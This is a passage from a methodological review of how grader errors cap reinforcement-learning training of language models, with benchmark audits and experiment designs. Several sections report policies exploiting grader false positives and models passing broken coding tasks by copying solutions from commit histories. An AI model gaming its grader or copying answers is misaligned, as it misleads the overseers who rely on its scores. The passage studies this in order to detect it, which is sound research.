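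In the example above, suppose the grader scores 10,000 independent responses at each of the two points, and people label 100 correct and 100 wrong ones each time. The 95% intervals for true accuracy are about 0.74 to 0.85 at the earlier point and 0.62 to 0.78 at the later one. The interval for the drop in accuracy runs from just below zero to about 20 percentage points, so this many labels would not quite be enough to confirm a ten-point loss. With 400 labels of each kind, the interval would run from 4 to 15 points.

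With very few labels, the correction can give impossible values. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) estimated one of its judge's error rates on a film catalogue from only three labelled examples, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero.

Responses to the same problem are also not independent, because they share its difficulty. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) handles similar dependence among comments on the same scientific paper by recalculating the corrected rate 10,000 times, each time drawing a new sample of whole papers and new error rates consistent with the calibration counts. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. The equivalent for a training run is to resample whole problems.

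The correction also assumes that the grader makes errors at the same rates on the calibration and test sets, but it allows the share of correct responses to differ between them. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) found that the correction's average bias stayed below 0.007 when only this share changed. A rival method gave intervals about nine times narrower, but its bias reached 0.14 under the same changes.

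Changes in the error rates distort the estimates much more. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared Gemma 3 12B's and Qwen 2.5 7B's answers to biology questions. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate. The judge, Mistral Large, had a J of only 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's, and its raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both scores with one shared set of error rates put Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95% interval that excluded zero.

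Using the judge's error rates for each model separately removed the confident wrong answer, but the interval then ran from −64 to +53 points. Fiedler had more success with PPI++, which starts from the accuracy on labelled responses and adjusts it using the judge's verdicts on unlabelled ones. The PPI++ estimate had the right sign but was too large, at about 15 points.

The same problem can arise within a single training run. If the policy's responses change enough, correcting the learning curve with error rates measured before training could make it less accurate.

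### Final tests with their own ceiling

The benchmark used to evaluate a finished model also has a grader. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 software problems from open-source projects, and a model's solution must pass tests the model cannot see. By early 2026, progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examined whether the remaining failures came from the models or the benchmark.

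OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. In one case, the tests import a function called get_annotation, but that name isn't in the problem description, so a working solution that uses another name fails.

The flawed problems make up about 16% of the benchmark. If no model could pass any of them, scores would level off at about 84%, only three points above the best score at the time. But models sometimes pass them because they have seen the solution. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had identified as almost impossible. In one, the model's reasoning mentioned release notes that named a parameter the tests required but the problem description omitted.

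OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. The best score on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's automated pipeline, with human checks, found 200 broken tasks, and a separate review by engineers found 249. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. Another audit, described in *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, found 15% to 24% of tasks unsolvable.

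If 30% of tasks were impossible to pass, no model could score above 70%. The best score was ten points higher, partly because some broken tasks accept incomplete solutions. The engineers named this as the most common problem in 9.4% of tasks, and the pipeline did so in 4.1%. Some models also copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. So a benchmark's ceiling can't be calculated from the share of broken tasks alone.

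These flaws can ruin an experiment on training graders. If training with a better grader enables a policy to solve more problems, but the final test rejects those solutions, the measured score will not rise. The experimenter could wrongly conclude that the old grader did not set the plateau.

### Setting up the runs

A controlled test needs a task with an exact check, so that the experimenter can deliberately add errors to the training grader's scores and still know the true score. Egashira and colleagues' arithmetic task is a good example. The exact check should score a large set of held-out problems throughout training, as the grader did in Khatri and colleagues' experiments.

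The flawed grader and the exact grader should each score the training problems and the held-out ones. If the policy learns a general trick, the flawed grader's scores will rise on both sets while the exact scores lag behind. If it memorises the training problems, both graders will give higher scores on those problems than on the held-out ones.

*Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) reports a run in which the model appears to have memorised its training problems. The model wrote programs in Dafny, a language whose software checks code against its specification. Its training reward ended at 0.752, but its reward on validation problems fell from a best of 0.581 to 0.539. The same grader scored both sets, so a trick for fooling the grader that worked on new problems should have raised the validation reward too.

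The experiment needs several versions, or arms, that differ only in the training reward:

| Arm | What earns a reward | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | A correct response | The level reached without grading errors |
| Random errors | A correct response, with verdicts reversed at random to give J = 0.8, 0.6 or 0.3 | Whether uninformed mistakes lower the ceiling |
| Patterned errors | A correct response, or a wrong one with a chosen feature | Whether the policy exploits the mistakes |
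| Random reward | Nothing in particular | How much the policy improves without information |
| Format reward | An answer in the required format | How much of the gain comes from formatting |

The last two arms guard against the improvements from uninformative rewards that Shao and colleagues found in Qwen models.

In the random arms, the grader's errors should be randomized separately for every response, even when a problem repeats. An error that recurs with the same problem acts like a wrong answer key and needs its own arm. The random arms should also have no KL penalty, because with one, even random errors can lower the endpoint.

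Random errors at a fixed rate are an incomplete control for patterned errors, because the patterned grader's error rates change as the model learns to exploit it. An additional arm could make random errors at the same rates as the patterned grader at each step. If both arms plateau at the same level, the loss of useful signal may be enough to explain the plateau. If the patterned arm ends lower, the particular behaviour that its grader rewarded probably did extra harm.

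Every arm should start from the same policy. In a language-model experiment by Moya and colleagues, all the methods started from the same checkpoint, and each was run five times. The researchers kept the correctness labels separate from the training reward, except in a method designed to use them for corrections.

### Separating speed from the ceiling

The experimenter can then fit the S-shaped curve from Khatri and colleagues to the exact scores in each arm. If random errors only make the average update smaller, training takes longer to reach each score, so the midpoint C_mid moves later but the ceiling A stays the same. Exploitable errors should lower A.

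Short runs can make random and exploitable grader errors look identical. Suppose all the arms start at 0.20 and have B = 1. The clean arm has a ceiling of 0.60 and a midpoint of 2,000 GPU-hours. Random errors change only the midpoint, to 4,000, while exploitable errors lower the ceiling to 0.45 and move the midpoint to 1,000. After 4,000 GPU-hours, both arms with errors score 0.40, while the clean arm scores 0.47. After 16,000 GPU-hours, the arm with random errors scores 0.52 and the arm with exploitable errors scores 0.44.

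Fitting the scores from each arm's own grader would create false differences between the ceilings. If the error rates stay constant, a true ceiling of A becomes FPR + J × A, while B and C_mid do not change. A true ceiling of 0.60 would appear as 0.62 with an FPR of 0.20 and an FNR of 0.10, but as 0.42 with an FPR of 0 and an FNR of 0.30.

Khatri and colleagues often fitted a curve to the first half of a run and checked its prediction against the second half. Every arm should pass this check, preferably with more than one shape of curve, since an S-curve and a power law can imply very different ceilings. Neither shape can describe a score that rises and then falls, so for an arm that collapses, the peak and final scores are more informative than a fitted ceiling.

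### Branching at the plateau

The most direct test is to save the policy and the optimiser's state at the plateau, then continue training in three ways: with the old grader, with a better grader, and with the old grader but more exploration. More exploration could mean sampling more attempts per problem or making the responses more varied. A fourth branch with both changes would help if the grader and exploration are both limiting progress, because each change might fail on its own.

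*RLVE* (2025) reports an example of branching. It started from an Nvidia model with 1.5 billion parameters that had levelled off after more than 20,000 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning on about 136,000 problems. Another 3,600 GPU-hours on the same problems raised the model's average score on six benchmarks by 0.49 points, while about 1,100 GPU-hours on new, automatically generated problems raised it by 3.37 points.

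This is good evidence that the model could still improve. It suggests that the training problems were the limit, but the new problems also came with their own graders, so it does not fully separate the effect of the data from the effect of the reward.

The table gives the results to expect from each kind of limit. "True score" means the exact score on held-out problems.

| What limits the run | Signs at the plateau | With a better grader | With more exploration |
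|---|---|---|---|
| Random grading errors | Steady error rates, and a true score that still creeps up | Faster progress to the same level | Little change, or slightly faster progress |
| Exploitable errors | A growing FPR, with the true score flat or falling | True score rises | Little lasting gain, and perhaps more exploitation |
| Rejection of all correct answers to some problems | No reward on problems that the policy sometimes solves | True score rises | Little change unless the policy finds a format the grader accepts |
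| Too little exploration | No correct attempts at many problems | Little change | True score rises |
| Too few training problems | Exact scores rise on training problems but not on held-out ones | Little change | Little change, but new problems help |
| Model size | Exact scores are flat on both sets | Little change | Little change, but a larger model helps |
| Optimiser settings | The clean arm also stalls or becomes unstable | Little change | Possible gain from less noisy updates |
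| KL penalty | The policy stops moving away from its starting point | True score rises | Little change, but a smaller penalty helps |
| Flawed final test | Reviewers find correct responses among its rejections | The test score barely moves, even if the true score rises | The same |

Some of these limits produce the same rewards. For example, a policy earns zero reward on a problem if it never solves it or if the grader always rejects its correct answers. The experimenter can distinguish these cases only by applying the exact check to the responses.

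The exploration branch is the hardest to interpret. *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (2025) warns that exploration interacts with optimisation and generalisation, which makes its effect hard to isolate during training. For example, sampling more attempts also makes each update less noisy. It uses more compute per step too, so the branches should have equal compute.

A policy that has already collapsed may also fail to recover under a better grader, because of the support limit. The experimenter should therefore branch from an earlier checkpoint as well, and compare the results with those of the arm that had the clean grader from the start.

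### How many runs are enough?

A single run can be misleading, even with an exact grader. In *Procedure without Judgment* (2026), small language models learned a task in which the best answer uses as few features as possible. After reinforcement learning, one model found exactly the smallest set in 56% of held-out episodes, up from 53%. In another run with the same reward and settings, starting from an independently trained copy of the model, the success rate fell to 6%. Its reward fell too, so it was not exploiting the grader. In a third case, all responses within each group earned the same reward at each of the 21 steps, so the model never received an update.

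Finding no significant difference between two arms does not show that they are equivalent, as Plesner and colleagues note about their own experiments with random reversals. Even when they reversed only 5% of groups, the 95% interval ran from 4.3 points below the clean score to 2.7 above it. The average difference was less than one point, but a substantial loss remains possible.

To show equivalence, researchers have to decide before they see the results what is the largest difference they would consider unimportant. The confidence interval for the difference must then lie entirely within that margin. By convention this is a 90% interval, which gives a 5% error rate at each end. Zhang took this approach with leaky Python tests.

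Ruling out small differences between two arms takes many runs. The final scores of four clean Qwen3 8B runs by Plesner and colleagues had a standard deviation of 1.3 points. If two arms vary by that much and are truly equal, an experimenter needs about 30 runs of each for an 80% chance of showing that they differ by less than one point. Showing that they differ by less than two points takes eight or nine runs of each. Each of the Qwen3 8B runs took about 64 GPU-hours, so the one-point comparison would take nearly 4,000.

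This calculation covers only variation between runs, and the choice of test problems also adds uncertainty. Fitted ceilings vary too, with a margin of error of about 0.02 in the experiments by Khatri and colleagues.

The result may also depend on the measure. When Plesner and colleagues reversed 40% of groups, pass@1 fell to 0.756, compared with 0.814 for clean training, but pass@16 matched the clean result.

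Testing several model families is just as important. Gupta and Joshi's survey includes 46 studies that train a policy, and 44 of them use a Qwen model. Some of these models may have been trained on the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. Problems published after a model's training cutoff are therefore a much safer test.

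### Auditing the grader again

After training, the experimenter has to measure the grader's errors again, on responses from the final policy. Sampling both accepted and rejected responses gives the true accuracy without assuming that the old error rates still hold:

true accuracy = m × (share of accepted responses that are correct) + (1 − m) × (share of rejected responses that are correct)

In the example where the FPR had drifted to 0.30, the grader accepts 72% of responses. Of the accepted responses, 87.5% are correct, compared with 25% of the rejected ones, so overall accuracy is 0.72 × 0.875 + 0.28 × 0.25 = 0.70. With 200 labels from each group, the 95% interval is about 4 points either side. The Rogan–Gladen correction would give about 6 points either side with 200 correct and 200 wrong responses, so it has little advantage once the final policy's responses have labels.

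The audit needs to include accepted responses, because exploitable errors are wrong responses that the grader accepts. Rechecking only a sample of rejections, as Cai and colleagues did to estimate false negatives, would miss these errors.

When no exact check exists, the auditor might be a person or a stronger model. A policy can learn to exploit a stronger model's errors too, so people should check at least a sample of that model's verdicts, especially on unusual responses that the training grader accepted.

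Gupta and Joshi propose a reporting protocol that covers much of this. They ask researchers to:

- identify the training grader and its settings, and describe the evaluation grader separately
- report both error rates, or J with an interval, on the policy's own responses at the start and end of training
- test false positives and false negatives separately, and try to fool any model used as a grader
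- record the oracle reward beside the training reward
- give the final and best checkpoints, pass@k as well as pass@1, and the variation between runs
- include random and format rewards, more than one model family, recent benchmarks and a check for leaked test problems
- break results down by problem and category, and release the grader's verdicts

They also advise against using entropy, a measure of how varied the policy's choices are, as a sign that training is healthy. The protocol would make it much easier to spot a grader that deteriorates during training. But it does not require fitted ceilings or branches at the plateau, so a study could follow it fully and still not show what set the limit.

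### Has anyone run the whole experiment?

No published study appears to have combined all these parts. Egashira and colleagues come closest on grading errors, but they did not fit saturation curves or branch their runs at the plateau. They prevented some plateaus by alternating the flawed grader with the oracle, but did not test whether a better grader could restart a run that had already stalled.

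Plesner and colleagues repeated their most important runs and tested models from three families, but they compared peak scores and scores at fixed checkpoints instead of estimating ceilings. The experiments in *Rate or Fate?* covered only random errors and stopped too early to show where the curves would level off.

Khatri and colleagues have the strongest evidence on fitting ceilings, but they did not vary the grader's accuracy. The branches in BroRL and RLVE changed the number of attempts or the training problems, but none changed only the grader.
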